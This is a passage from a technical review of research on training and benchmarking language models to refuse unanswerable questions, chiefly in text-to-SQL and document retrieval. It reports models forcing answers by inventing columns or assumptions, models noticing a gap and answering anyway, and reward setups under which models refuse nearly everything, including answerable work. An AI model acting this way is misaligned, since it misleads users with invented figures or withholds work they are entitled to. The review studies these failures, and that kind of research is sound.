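The exact figures need some caution. Several models' scores for deleted fields are multiples of 1/59, which suggests that the category has about 59 questions, each worth nearly two percentage points. The test also shares its templates, metrics and style of refusal with the training data, so it shows that the model learned this task well but not how it would perform on another company's schema.

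Midway through reinforcement learning, the model began forcing answers to unanswerable questions, for example by treating a customer ID as a measure of business opportunities. Tian and colleagues say that the penalty for incorrect queries then corrected this. In the printed equations, a forced query that runs loses the accuracy reward but receives no other penalty, so their program may follow the rule in the text rather than the equations.

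They also trained versions without one part of the reward:

| Part removed | Average over all categories | Deleted field | Undefined metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.48% | 93.31% | 92.27% |
| Grammar | 87.70% | 87.37% | 90.71% |
| Format | 88.10% | 88.12% | 89.15% |
| Partial credit for query structure | 89.11% | 93.31% | 89.94% |
| Length | 89.66% | 90.20% | 90.71% |

Removing the grammar reward hurt performance most, both overall and for deleted fields. This is plausible because that reward helps separate queries from text. But every version kept the similarity reward, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the model gained from matching the reference refusals. With so few questions per category, differences of two or three points may be noise.

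### Paying separately for the reason

Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, reward the refusal and the reason as separate achievements. They define unanswerable questions as clear ones that the supplied information can't settle, which comes close to a knowledge deficit. Their reward adds 1 point for correct format to one of the following:

| Response | Question is answerable | Question is unanswerable |
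|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", without the right reason | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with the right reason | −1 | 1.0 |

A second language model, the verifier, checks the reason against a reference. Unlike an embedding comparison, it can in principle accept a reason worded quite differently from the reference and reject one that names the wrong item.

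Suppose a model writes five responses, the number Zhai and colleagues use, to an unanswerable question. One refuses and names what is missing, one only refuses, and three answer anyway. With the format point, their rewards are 2.0, 1.3 and 1.0, and their advantages are about +1.91, +0.10 and −0.67. Training barely encourages the bare refusal in this group. Once most responses name what is missing, a bare refusal earns less than the average reward and training discourages it.

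The verifier is stricter than o4-mini, a stronger model. On 174 explanations of unanswerable mathematics problems, it rejected 94 of the 153 that o4-mini accepted, and accepted only two that o4-mini rejected. Many good explanations would therefore earn only 0.3. This is a milder version of the problem in BAR-SQL, because the model still gets more for such a refusal than for a forced answer. A strict verifier also makes it harder for a model to earn the reward with vague reasons.

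Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples from mathematics, medicine, reading comprehension and other fields, with reasoning traces written by the larger model DeepSeek-V3. For reinforcement learning, they used problems from Song and colleagues' dataset, about 30% of them unanswerable. These problems come in answerable and unanswerable versions, much like restored pairs.

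The untrained models in their comparison show why naming needs attention of its own:

| Model | Unanswerable questions refused | Refused with the right reason | Share of refusals with the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 33.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 47.2% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 9.4% | 0.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 56.9% | 30.7% | 54.0% |
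| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 46.5% | 89.1% |
| Abstain-R1 (3B) | 68.1% | 55.1% | 80.9% |

Llama refused a third of the unanswerable questions but never gave a reason that the judge accepted. Some of this is habit, since Qwen2.5 7B could explain many of its refusals but didn't until the prompt included an example. When the prompt had five worked examples, one of them a refusal with a reason, Qwen gave the right reason for 36.7% of the questions, although it refused no more often than before.

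The reward for giving the right reason contributed much less than fine-tuning. Without that reward, the trained model still gave the right reason for 50.2% of unanswerable questions and in about 78% of its refusals, compared with 81% of refusals for the full version. A version that skipped fine-tuning refused 65.1% of unanswerable questions but gave the right reason for only 8.5%. A weak model rarely writes an explanation that satisfies a strict verifier, so reinforcement learning has few correct explanations to reward until the model has seen examples.

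### How sure a model should be before it refuses

The size of these rewards determines when refusing is the better choice. Let *u* be the probability that a question is unanswerable, *a* the model's accuracy on questions that are answerable, and *k* the probability that it gives the right reason when it correctly refuses. Let λ be the penalty for a false refusal, which is 1 in Abstain-R1. The format point is the same either way and drops out, which leaves these expected rewards:

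$$\text{Refuse: } u(0.3 + 0.7k) - (1-u)\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{Answer: } (1-u)\,a$$

Refusing pays when the left side is larger, which means when

$$u > \frac{a + \lambda}{a + \lambda + 0.3 + 0.7k}$$

| Accuracy on answerable questions | Always gives the right reason: no penalty | With penalty | Never gives the right reason: no penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 57% | 50% | 81% |
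| 60% | 38% | 62% | 67% | 84% |
| 90% | 47% | 66% | 75% | 86% |

The penalty keeps the threshold for refusing at 50% or higher, however weak the model is. Without it, a model that gets only 30% of answerable questions right should refuse whenever it estimates at least a 23% chance that something is missing, so it should refuse many questions merely because they are hard.

The table also shows a useful side effect of rewarding reasons. A model that can name what is missing should refuse more readily than one that only suspects something is missing, because its refusals earn a higher reward. This seems right for a company, since the manager can act once they know what is missing.

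GRPO complicates the picture by rescaling the rewards for each question separately, so a trained model won't settle exactly at these thresholds. But the experiments moved in the expected direction when Zhai and colleagues changed the penalty:

| Penalty for a false refusal | Correct answers to answerable questions | False refusals | Unanswerable questions refused | Refused with the right reason |
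|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Most of the effect came from having any penalty at all. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 reduced false refusals slightly and increased correct ones. The formula doesn't predict that increase, which may come from chance variation between training runs.

The same calculation works for BAR-SQL. If a model gets 90% of answerable questions right and refuses in the reference wording, refusing has a higher expected reward than writing a query once the chance that the question calls for a refusal exceeds 61% under the equation as printed, or 49% under the rule in the text. Both thresholds would be higher if they accounted for partial credit for wrong queries. If the model refuses in its own words and falls below a similarity of 0.90, refusing never has the higher expected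 reward under the printed equation, because the refusal scores the same as a forced query when something is missing and lower when nothing is.

### The price in correct answers

Zhai and colleagues say that Abstain-R1 preserves performance on answerable questions. Measured against the untrained model, this is true and even modest, since accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. But reinforcement learning on mathematics would have raised it anyway. When they left the unanswerable questions out of training, the model reached 67.5%:

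| Out of 100 answerable questions | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.8 | 32.4 | 18.8 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 32.0 | 0.5 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 22.4 | 20.4 |

This comparison is fairer for anyone deciding whether to include unanswerable questions, and by this measure including them led to about ten fewer correct answers in every hundred. The extra refusals replaced roughly as many correct answers as wrong ones. Two thirds of the model's answers would otherwise have been correct, so refusing at random would have replaced about twice as many correct answers as wrong ones. The model was therefore somewhat selective, but much less so than the word "preserves" suggests.

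However, refusals on unanswerable questions rose from 4.4% to 68.1%, a large gain. Whether that is a good trade depends on how common such questions are. If 50 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, Abstain-R1 would refuse about 32 more of them. On the other 950, it would give about 91 fewer wrong answers and 98 fewer correct ones. A company that considers a wrong figure much worse than a refusal would accept this, but its managers would notice the roughly 190 needless refusals.

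Zhai and colleagues also trained a model by imitation alone, fine-tuning it on traces for the whole reinforcement learning dataset. It refused 78.4% of unanswerable questions and gave the right reason for 63.6%, both better than Abstain-R1, but it answered only 47.1% of answerable questions correctly. Reinforcement learning mainly helped by recovering correct answers to answerable questions that were lost with imitation alone.

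### Rewards that make a model always or never refuse

Much of the research on refusal uses no labels for which questions are answerable. It concerns factual questions that have an answer, which the model may or may not know, and developers want the model to admit ignorance instead of guessing. In this setting, a small change in the reward can make a model refuse almost every question or almost none.

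Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions that people had typed into Google. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, refusals soon fell to zero, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, the model quickly began to refuse more and answer fewer questions correctly. In the worst case, with small batches of training questions, it refused everything. All the responses in a group then received the same reward, so their advantages were zero and training could not move the model back toward answering.

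Gao and colleagues trace this "abstention trap" to groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals, which are common early in training. If *f* is the share of refusals in such a group, the advantage of each refusal is

$$A_{\text{refuse}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a refusal that earns slightly more than a wrong answer gets the same advantage as one that earns far more. One refusal among 15 wrong answers always gets an advantage of +3.87, as in the BAR-SQL example above.

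An experiment with search agents, which look up documents in several steps before answering, shows how little it takes. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave a correct answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal a fixed reward between them:

| Starting point | Reward for refusing | Correct | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% |
| No fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
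| Fine-tuned on successful searches | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuned on successful searches | 0.20 | 48.8% | 23.9% |
| Fine-tuned on successful searches | 0.80 | 42.6% | 44.1% |

A reward of 0.05 for refusing was enough to make the model stop searching. The formula explains why such a small reward could have this effect, and it also suggests why fine-tuning helped. If even one of 16 responses is correct and earns 1, the group's average reward rises above 0.05 and refusing becomes worse than average. A model that can already search well produces groups with a correct response more often.

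Adding unanswerable questions had equally uneven effects. Without fine-tuning, a 30% share of such questions made the agent refuse 52.2% of test questions and lowered its accuracy from 47.2% to 30.5%. After fine-tuning, the same share made it refuse only 1.8%. Zhang and colleagues interpret the low refusal rate as stubborn overconfidence. But the test questions all have known answers, so the rate doesn't show what the agent does when a question has none.

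Both groups solve the problem by making the reward for refusing depend on the question. In KARL, if at least one response in the set generated for a question is correct, the model could have answered, so refusals and wrong answers both get −1. If none is correct, refusals get +1 and wrong answers −1. To keep the model from settling on refusals too early, Gao and colleagues first train it with this adaptive reward on half of the data and ordinary right-or-wrong rewards on the other half, then use the adaptive reward on all of it. When they used right-or-wrong rewards on all the data in the first stage, the model stopped refusing and never started again, because it no longer produced any refusals to reinforce.

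| Reward (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Right or wrong | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Fixed reward for refusing | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that KARL cut wrong answers by 38.6 percentage points while raising accuracy by 4. Those figures compare KARL with the untrained model, which is an easy baseline to beat, as it was for Abstain-R1. Compared with a model trained on a simple right-or-wrong reward, KARL gave 27 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions, but also nearly 14 fewer correct ones.

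Zhang and colleagues instead measure in advance how often the agent answers each training question correctly. If that rate is *p*, the reward for refusing starts at

$$1 - p^{\gamma}$$

where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.2, refusing a question that the agent gets right 90% of the time earns about 0.02, and refusing one that it gets right 5% of the time earns about 0.45. The program also lowers the reward whenever the agent refuses more often than these rates imply. With fine-tuning, this agent answered 52.9% of questions correctly and refused 19.2%. It beat the agent with a fixed reward of 0.20 on accuracy, and its answers were also slightly more often correct when it gave one.

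Neither method transfers directly to missing definitions. In variant B, a model may guess the company's rule correctly, or use a wrong rule that happens to return the right number. After one such success, KARL would classify the question as answerable and penalise refusals. Developers who delete the definition themselves already know which response is right, so they don't need to infer answerability from the model's performance.

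Those labels also protect BAR-SQL and Abstain-R1 from the abstention trap. When a question is answerable and every attempt at it fails, a refusal still scores lower than a wrong answer. Abstain-R1 gives −1 for the refusal and 0 for the wrong answer, while BAR-SQL gives 1.0 in total for the refusal and at least 1.9 for a wrong query that runs.

Both rewards train a model to admit when the company's definitions are incomplete, but not when the query is too difficult for it. If the definition of net new leads is in the context and the model can't work out the query, it still learns to give the manager its best guess.

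## How well models tell a missing definition from an answerable question

A model that has to choose between writing a query and refusing can make two mistakes. In variant B, where the definition of net new leads is missing, a query is a forced answer. If the definition is there and the model still declines, that is a false refusal. Each mistake has its own rate:

$$\text{forced-answer rate} = \frac{\text{forced answers}}{\text{unanswerable questions}} \qquad \text{false-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{false refusals}}{\text{answerable questions}}$$

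The invented counts below show why a single refusal rate is a poor measure of whether a model refuses the right questions. Three models each receive 1,000 questions, 100 of which need a field or definition that the context lacks.

| Model | Correct refusals | Forced answers | False refusals | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| C | 90 | 10 | 360 | 450 |

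Models A and B both refuse 10% of all questions, but B refuses answerable and unanswerable questions at the same rate, so its refusals don't indicate whether a question is answerable. Models A and C both refuse 90% of the unanswerable questions, but C also refuses 360 managers whose questions it could have answered. As a result, only 20% of C's refusals are correct, compared with 90% of A's.

### One score for both errors

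*TrustSQL*, the 2024 benchmark of reliability in text-to-SQL, combines the two errors in one score with a penalty *c* that the tester chooses:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct query | 1 | – |
| Wrong or unsupported query | −*c* | −*c* |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 |

Suppose that 90% of the queries each invented model writes for answerable questions are correct. The totals are then:

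| Model | *c* = 0 | *c* = 5 | *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 891 | 396 | −99 |
| B | 739 | −116 | −971 |
| C | 576 | 256 | −64 |
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With no penalty, model B scores higher than C even though B can't distinguish the two kinds of question. Model A scores higher than C until the penalty reaches 9, but by then a model that refuses every question scores higher than both. The ranking therefore depends on how much worse a wrong figure is than no figure, which a hospital and a sales department would judge differently.

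The score also mixes forced answers with ordinary SQL mistakes. Model A loses points for 99 queries, but only 10 are forced answers. A developer who wants to know whether a model detects missing definitions still needs the two rates.

### General-purpose models on a company's data

Tian and colleagues tested their own model and five general-purpose models on Ent-SQL-Bench, their test set of 1,262 questions. About half the questions call for a query. The general-purpose models had no training on the company's data and relied on the prompt.

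| Model | Deleted field | Undefined metric | Ambiguous question | Standard query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 18.64% | 87.50% | 16.13% | 60.56% |
| GPT-5 | 13.79% | 70.49% | 5.56% | 46.48% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 34.38% | 2.15% | 22.54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.69% | 17.19% | 0% | 47.89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 10.34% | 0% | 52.69% |

All five models did better on undefined metrics than on deleted fields, and Claude did far better. BAR-SQL, the small trained model, scored above 92% on both. Gemini 3 Pro wrote more standard queries correctly than GPT-5 but refused far fewer questions about undefined metrics, so skill at writing queries did not predict skill at refusing.

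Claude got roughly 11 of about 59 questions right when a field was deleted, and 56 of about 64 when a metric was undefined. This difference is much too large to be chance. On deleted fields, Claude got only about three more questions right than GPT-5, which is too few to show a real difference between the models.

### Why a deleted field might be harder to notice

Tian and colleagues report that the general-purpose models tended to invent columns for missing dimensions, but they don't explain why these cases were so much harder. The explanations here are conjecture.

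"High-intent leads" is the name of the missing item, so a model can look for that phrase and find that it is absent. A question about the L9 contains a value but no field name, so the model first has to work out that the L9 is a car series and then check whether any field could hold a car series.

The rest of the prompt may also suggest that the field exists. A business rule in BAR-SQL's published prompt defines grouping "by vehicle" as grouping by series. If the developers delete `series_name` from the schema but keep that rule, a model has some reason to think a series field exists. The table that normally holds the series also has a product line field, which a model might reasonably try instead. If this happened, some of the low scores reflect imperfect deletions.

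Finally, the undefined metrics may be easy to recognize because the context can also lack the fields a formula would need, as in the conversion-rate example.

### Was the comparison fair?

BAR-SQL had a large advantage because its training and test questions share templates and a style of refusal. Its lead therefore doesn't show that a 1.7-billion-parameter model is generally better than Claude at recognising missing knowledge.

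A short note told the general-purpose models that a question might be ambiguous, lack necessary information or fall outside the database, and that they should decide whether to output "SQL or clarification requests accordingly". The note mentions a "conclusion" as another possible output but never says that the model may refuse. The one worked example in the published prompt ends in a query.

GPT-4o judged each text response against a reference, which was a refusal when a field had been deleted. A model that followed the note might have replied to variant A with "Which field identifies the car series?" That is a sensible response from a model that has detected the missing field, but it doesn't mean the same thing as "this query is not supported". The prompts printed in the paper don't include GPT-4o's judging instructions, so they don't show how it treated such replies.

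Strict judging can't fully explain Claude's low score on undefined fields, though. Claude scored 87.50% on undefined metrics with the same note and the same judge, so GPT-4o evidently accepted refusals in Claude's own words. GPT-4o would have to be much stricter about fields than about metrics to produce a gap of nearly 70 points.

The scores don't show how often models answer when a definition is missing or refuse when the question is answerable. When a model fails on a deleted field, it may have answered anyway or written a text response that the judge rejected. When it fails on a standard query, it may have written a wrong query or refused. Claude failed on 39% of standard queries, and the published table doesn't show how many of those failures were refusals.

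### Noticing a gap with and without a warning

Lin and colleagues tested 16 models, including several from the second half of 2026, on PremiseSQL, their benchmark that pairs 1,800 flawed questions with the 1,800 originals. Each model saw every question under three prompts. The first asked only for a query and a reason, though the model could leave the query empty. The second added that the question might contain errors and told the model to check whether it was valid. The third stated that the question was flawed, which was false for half of the questions.

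| Prompt | Flaws noticed | Cause correctly identified | Original questions that got a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 31.9% | 31.1% | 98.8% |
| "May contain errors" | 67.2% | 61.9% | 90.3% |
| "Is flawed" | 93.1% | 79.0% | 52.3% |

Without a warning, the models missed two thirds of the flaws but almost never refused a good question. A mild warning more than doubled the share of flaws they noticed, but it also raised false refusals from about 1% to 10%. Falsely telling the models that a question was flawed raised false refusals to almost half. The models seem to rely on the warning or statement in the prompt instead of checking the question against the schema, which would have shown nothing wrong with the original questions.

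The averages hide large differences:

| Model | No warning: flaws noticed | Mild warning: flaws noticed | Mild warning: originals that got a query | "Is flawed": originals that got a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26.1% | 70.2% | 89.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 41.7% | 71.7% | 95.5% | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 57.9% | 96.2% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2% | 67.3% | 96.9% | 78.8% |
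| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 27.2% | 70.6% | 99.5% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42.2% | 89.8% | 45.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.5% | 72.3% | 73.7% | 0.4% |

With the mild warning, DeepSeek V3.2 detected the most flaws, so it would rank first on that column alone. But it also didn't write a query for more than half of the good questions, much like model C above. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview detected fewer flaws but refused almost no good questions, so it is closer to model A.

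Newer models notice more flaws without help. Claude improved from 28% to 49% between versions 4.6 and 5.5, and OpenAI's models improved from 26% to 42% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6.1-Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score of the 16 models but still missed about half of the flaws. When the prompt included the mild warning, GPT-6.1-Sol was no longer clearly better than GPT-5.4 at noticing flaws, though it wrote queries for more of the good questions.

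Half of the questions in this test are flawed, which makes the models' flags look more reliable than they would be in practice. With the mild warning, the models flagged a question as invalid 25,119 times and were right 80% of the time. If only 50 of 1,000 questions were flawed, models with the same error rates would flag about 35 of the flawed questions and 166 of the good ones, so more than four in five flags would be wrong.

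Lin and colleagues also ran the queries for 1,726 of the original questions. Without a warning, the models answered 71.3% of them correctly. The mild warning lowered this to 65.2%, and the false statement lowered it to 39.9%. Among the queries the models wrote, the share that were correct rose only slightly, from 72.2% to 76.2%, so the models weren't mainly withholding queries that would have been wrong.

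### Which gaps models miss

PremiseSQL has nine kinds of flaw with 200 questions each. Several of them resemble the variants of the car example. These are the average results with the mild warning:

| Kind of flaw | Example | Noticed | Cause identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear intent | "What is the situation with their followers?" | 19.3% | 13.1% |
| Ambiguity | The product with the "highest sales", by orders, quantity or revenue | 24.2% | 13.8% |
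| Table or column removed (variant A) | A character's powers, after removal of part of the schema | 58.6% | 47.4% |
| Missing constraint (variant D) | Coin prices "in that day", with no date | 61.1% | 54.3% |
| Undefined concept (closest to variant B) | The yearly number of "impactful reviews" | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| External knowledge needed | Films with an Oscar nomination | 86.1% | 84.1% |
| Beyond what SQL can do | A forecast for the next five years | 90.0% | 83.8% |
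| Request for something the schema never had | An actor's email address | 92.3% | 91.5% |
| Contradiction within the question | A film released both in 1945 and after 2000 | 97.2% | 96.6% |

The models did well when a question contained an obvious conflict and badly when it was ambiguous. Their results on undefined concepts fell in between, and they detected these more often than removed tables or columns. The order is the same on Ent-SQL-Bench, but the difference is 17 points here, compared with 69 for Claude on that benchmark.

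The models noticed that the schema lacked something they needed far more often when the question asked for an actor's email address than when it asked for a character's powers. A language model had rewritten the email question to ask for something absent, so the question names the missing field. The powers question was unchanged, but part of the schema had been removed. That part may be a table that links two others, which no ordinary question would mention.

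A deletion example removes a definition that the question needs, such as a schema. A benchmark that instead adds strange requests to questions will make models look better at handling deletions than they are. But some of the questions with the schema removed may still have been answerable, because they did not go through the two-stage review.

Undefined concepts lead models to force the kind of answers that cause trouble in companies. One question asks how many "serious allergies" a patient has, but the database describes allergies without recording their severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the descriptions for the words "serious" and "severe" and treated the result as the answer. ChatGLM-5.1 replied that the number could not be determined without a severity field.

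Lin and colleagues also classified 8,000 failed responses by what the model had done, and counted a label only when two other models agreed on it. In 89% of the 926 failures on undefined concepts, the model had added its own assumption, such as a value or a stand-in for the missing concept.

### When the model can ask or explain

In ABISS, Sullutrone and colleagues let a model write a query, ask a clarifying question or explain why no answer is possible. If it asks, a simulated user replies, made up of three open models that are given the intended meaning of the original question.

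The benchmark has 5,855 questions about 22 databases. For the main test, Sullutrone and colleagues drew two subsets, of 988 and 1,066 questions, each split equally among 13 subcategories. Ten models first classified each question and then tried to deal with it.

The best classifier, Claude Haiku 5.5, correctly labelled 79.0% of questions as answerable, ambiguous or unanswerable on one subset and 83.3% on the other. The weakest, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 51.6% and 56.1%. Seven of the 13 subcategories are kinds of ambiguity, so a model that labelled every question ambiguous would score about 54%.

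Most of the errors were on ambiguous questions, and the models judged about half of these answerable. When they recognised the type, they named the right subcategory about 90% of the time, compared with 26% for guessing. In *RefusalBench*, by contrast, models often gave the wrong reason for refusing.

The models did much better on unanswerable questions. When they relied on their own classification, they gave an acceptable explanation for an average of 82.4% of these questions in the first subset and 84.1% in the second. With the correct label in the prompt, the averages rose to 89.7% and 91.0%. The standard was demanding, because a majority of three judging models, which were told what was missing, had to accept each explanation, and an apology alone would not pass.

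There are several likely reasons why the scores are so much higher than in PremiseSQL or Ent-SQL-Bench:

- Every prompt described the three types of question and the response that each one calls for.
- A language model wrote the questions to need something absent, so they resemble the email address more than a deletion.
- One of the four unanswerable subcategories consists of questions that have nothing to do with the database, which should be easy to reject.
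- Sullutrone and colleagues discarded an unanswerable question if another model found a query that the judges accepted.

The last step, which most deletion datasets lack, checks whether the question can still be answered without the deleted definition. This makes the labels more trustworthy but may also remove borderline questions, where a model is most likely to give a plausible answer anyway.

Sullutrone and colleagues don't publish a false-refusal rate in their main results, but one comparison suggests it was low. On the first subset, the models answered 69.6% of answerable questions correctly when they relied on their own classification and 69.7% when the prompt told them that the question was answerable. If they had been refusing many of these questions by mistake, the correct label should have raised their accuracy by more. Their failures on answerable questions were probably almost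 all wrong queries rather than refusals.

### Gaps in company documents

A model can check a database's fixed schema completely, but with a stack of documents it has to judge whether some passage contains enough evidence. Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EnterpriseRAG* with questions from the logs of working systems in six fields, including medicine, law, finance and energy. The researchers work for China Mobile, and the questions and documents are in Chinese.

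In 227 test cases, the documents are on topic but don't contain enough information to answer the question. Only 12 of these gaps occurred naturally, and the researchers constructed the rest. Each question also comes with an average of about eight instructions, covering matters such as format, role and citation.

| Model | Refused when the documents fell short |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.7% |
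| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6.6% |

These scores are much lower than those for unanswerable questions in ABISS, and the models are at least a generation older. The long lists of instructions may have distracted the models. The heavy formatting also pushes a model towards producing a full document, and a refusal looks like a failure to deliver one.

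The scoring rule also explains part of the result. Miao and colleagues count a response as a refusal only if the model says that it can't answer from the documents, so an answer from the model's own knowledge fails. That rule is right for a question about how a company defines revenue, but it is harsher for a medical or legal question whose answer the model may well know.

Miao and colleagues also compared questions with and without explicit instructions on handling evidence, such as reporting missing information. With these instructions, all 13 models recognised contradictions between documents significantly more often, but only two refused significantly more often. A model can find a contradiction by comparing the documents, but detecting missing evidence requires working out what evidence would be sufficient. The questions with instructions were different from those without, so the comparison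 isn't a controlled experiment.

The benchmark doesn't report how often the models refused when the documents were sufficient. A model that refused every question would score 100%, so the table ranks the models by how often they refuse, not by how well they tell sufficient documents from insufficient ones.

### Does reasoning help?

The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention, including underspecified questions, false premises and questions with unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training is supposed to help most. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that models refuse less after reinforcement learning on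 solvable problems alone.

Miao and colleagues found the opposite on company documents. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B refused 18.1 percentage points more often than the standard version when evidence was missing. A reasoning model can check each document before it answers, which may matter more in this setting. But the result comes from one pair of models, and nobody measured false refusals, so the reasoning version may just refuse more in general.

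It is also unclear whether larger models do better. With the mild warning in PremiseSQL, the 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 detected 78.0% of flaws and the 397-billion-parameter version 72.3%. The smaller model also wrote queries for more of the questions without flaws. The newest results, from PremiseSQL and ABISS, do not separate the effect of reasoning training from other changes between versions.

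### What can be compared

The four benchmarks differ in almost everything that affects a score:

| Benchmark | How the gap arises | What the prompt says | What counts as success | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ent-SQL-Bench, Tian and colleagues | Deleted field or undefined metric | Questions may lack information | Response matches a reference refusal | Not separated from wrong queries |
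| PremiseSQL, Lin and colleagues | Rewritten question or reduced schema | Nothing, a warning or a false statement | Model recognises a flaw | Measured on the originals |
| ABISS, Sullutrone and colleagues | New question that needs something absent | Describes all three types of question | Judges accept the explanation | Only indirect evidence |
| EnterpriseRAG, Miao and colleagues | Documents with insufficient evidence | Sometimes how to handle evidence | Any clear refusal | Not measured |

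Results for Claude models vary widely across benchmarks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet handled 19% of the deleted fields in Ent-SQL-Bench, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 43% of the gaps in EnterpriseRAG. Claude Opus 5.5 detected 49% of the flaws in PremiseSQL without being warned, and Claude Haiku 5.5 explained 88% of the unanswerable questions on the first ABISS subset. These are different models, but differences between the tests probably explain more of the variation.

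Comparisons within a benchmark are safer, and some give the same result in more than one benchmark. In all three database benchmarks, ambiguous questions are harder to recognise than missing information, except for deleted fields in Ent-SQL-Bench, which models recognised about as poorly as ambiguous questions. Two benchmarks test undefined terms separately from fields removed from the schema, and in both, models miss the removed fields more often. The prompt also makes a large difference, at least in PremiseSQL, where Lin and colleagues varied it and kept the questions the same.

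None of these benchmarks reports results for variant B. The undefined concepts in PremiseSQL come closest, because related fields are still available for the model to use by mistake. Claude's 87.50% on undefined metrics in Ent-SQL-Bench probably overestimates performance on variant B, since those metrics may have no related fields.

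## From noticing a gap to refusing

A model that writes a query for variant B, where the definition of net new leads is missing, may have overlooked the gap. It may also have written in its reasoning trace that no rule defines the metric, decided that counting rows was close enough, and carried on. The manager gets the same wrong table in both cases, but the remedies differ. Better detection would address the first failure, but in the second the model has already detected the gap and needs to stop instead of answering.

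### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Gu and colleagues, whose formal test for answerability appeared earlier, measured these two failures separately. Their test questions lack a necessary condition and come from mathematics, history, science and medicine. One judging model decides whether the response recognised that something was missing, and another judgement covers whether the final answer abstains. From these they calculate how often a model abstains once it has noticed:

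$$\text{abstention at detection} = \frac{\text{questions where the model noticed and abstained}}{\text{questions where the model noticed}}$$

Five annotators labelled 300 responses for each judgement, and the judge matched their labels about 96% of the time. However, the judge is told in advance that the question is faulty, so it could count ordinary hesitation as recognition. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) uses a stricter judge, which reads only the question and the trace, not the final answer, and doesn't count hesitation or recalculation alone as recognition.

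Gu and colleagues began with what they call frontier models, which solved most answerable questions but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of those with missing information. (The lowest figure belongs to an open model with 14 billion parameters, so "frontier" is generous.) They then trained two open models with plain GRPO, which here means a reward for the right final response and nothing else. Out of every 100 questions with missing information, the models responded like this:

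| Model | Refused | Noticed the gap but answered | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, untrained | 18.6 | 26.7 | 54.7 |
| The same, after plain GRPO | 52.7 | 12.0 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, untrained | 21.1 | 31.8 | 47.1 |
| The same, after plain GRPO | 63.6 | 14.2 or 5.8 | 22.2 or 30.6 |

The last row has two versions because the paper gives Qwen's detection rate after training as 77.8% in one place and 69.4% in another. If the higher figure is right, Qwen answered anyway in 18% of the cases where it noticed the missing definition, compared with 8% if the lower one is right, so the remaining difference between detection and abstention is uncertain. In every row, though, more forced answers come from the model not noticing the missing definition than from noticing it and answering anyway.

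Prompting worked about as well as this training. When Gu and colleagues told the untrained models to first check whether all the necessary information was there, DeepSeek abstained on 52.7% of the faulty questions and Qwen on 65.8%.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that on questions that called for abstention, models often identified the missing information within about the first quarter of the trace, then kept reasoning. The researchers designed a GRPO reward that penalises reasoning beyond that point. It raised abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened traces by 44%.

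They also gave some of the questions to people. The 83 participants in the analysis spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and identified both kinds well above chance. But the experiment made identifying them easier for people than for the models, because each participant had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable" before a box for the answer appeared, while the models could start solving straight away.

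### Deciding before solving

Judge-Then-Solve, the method that Gu and colleagues propose, makes a model take the same kind of decision first. The trace has to follow a fixed order:

1. The model lists what the question supplies and what it asks for.
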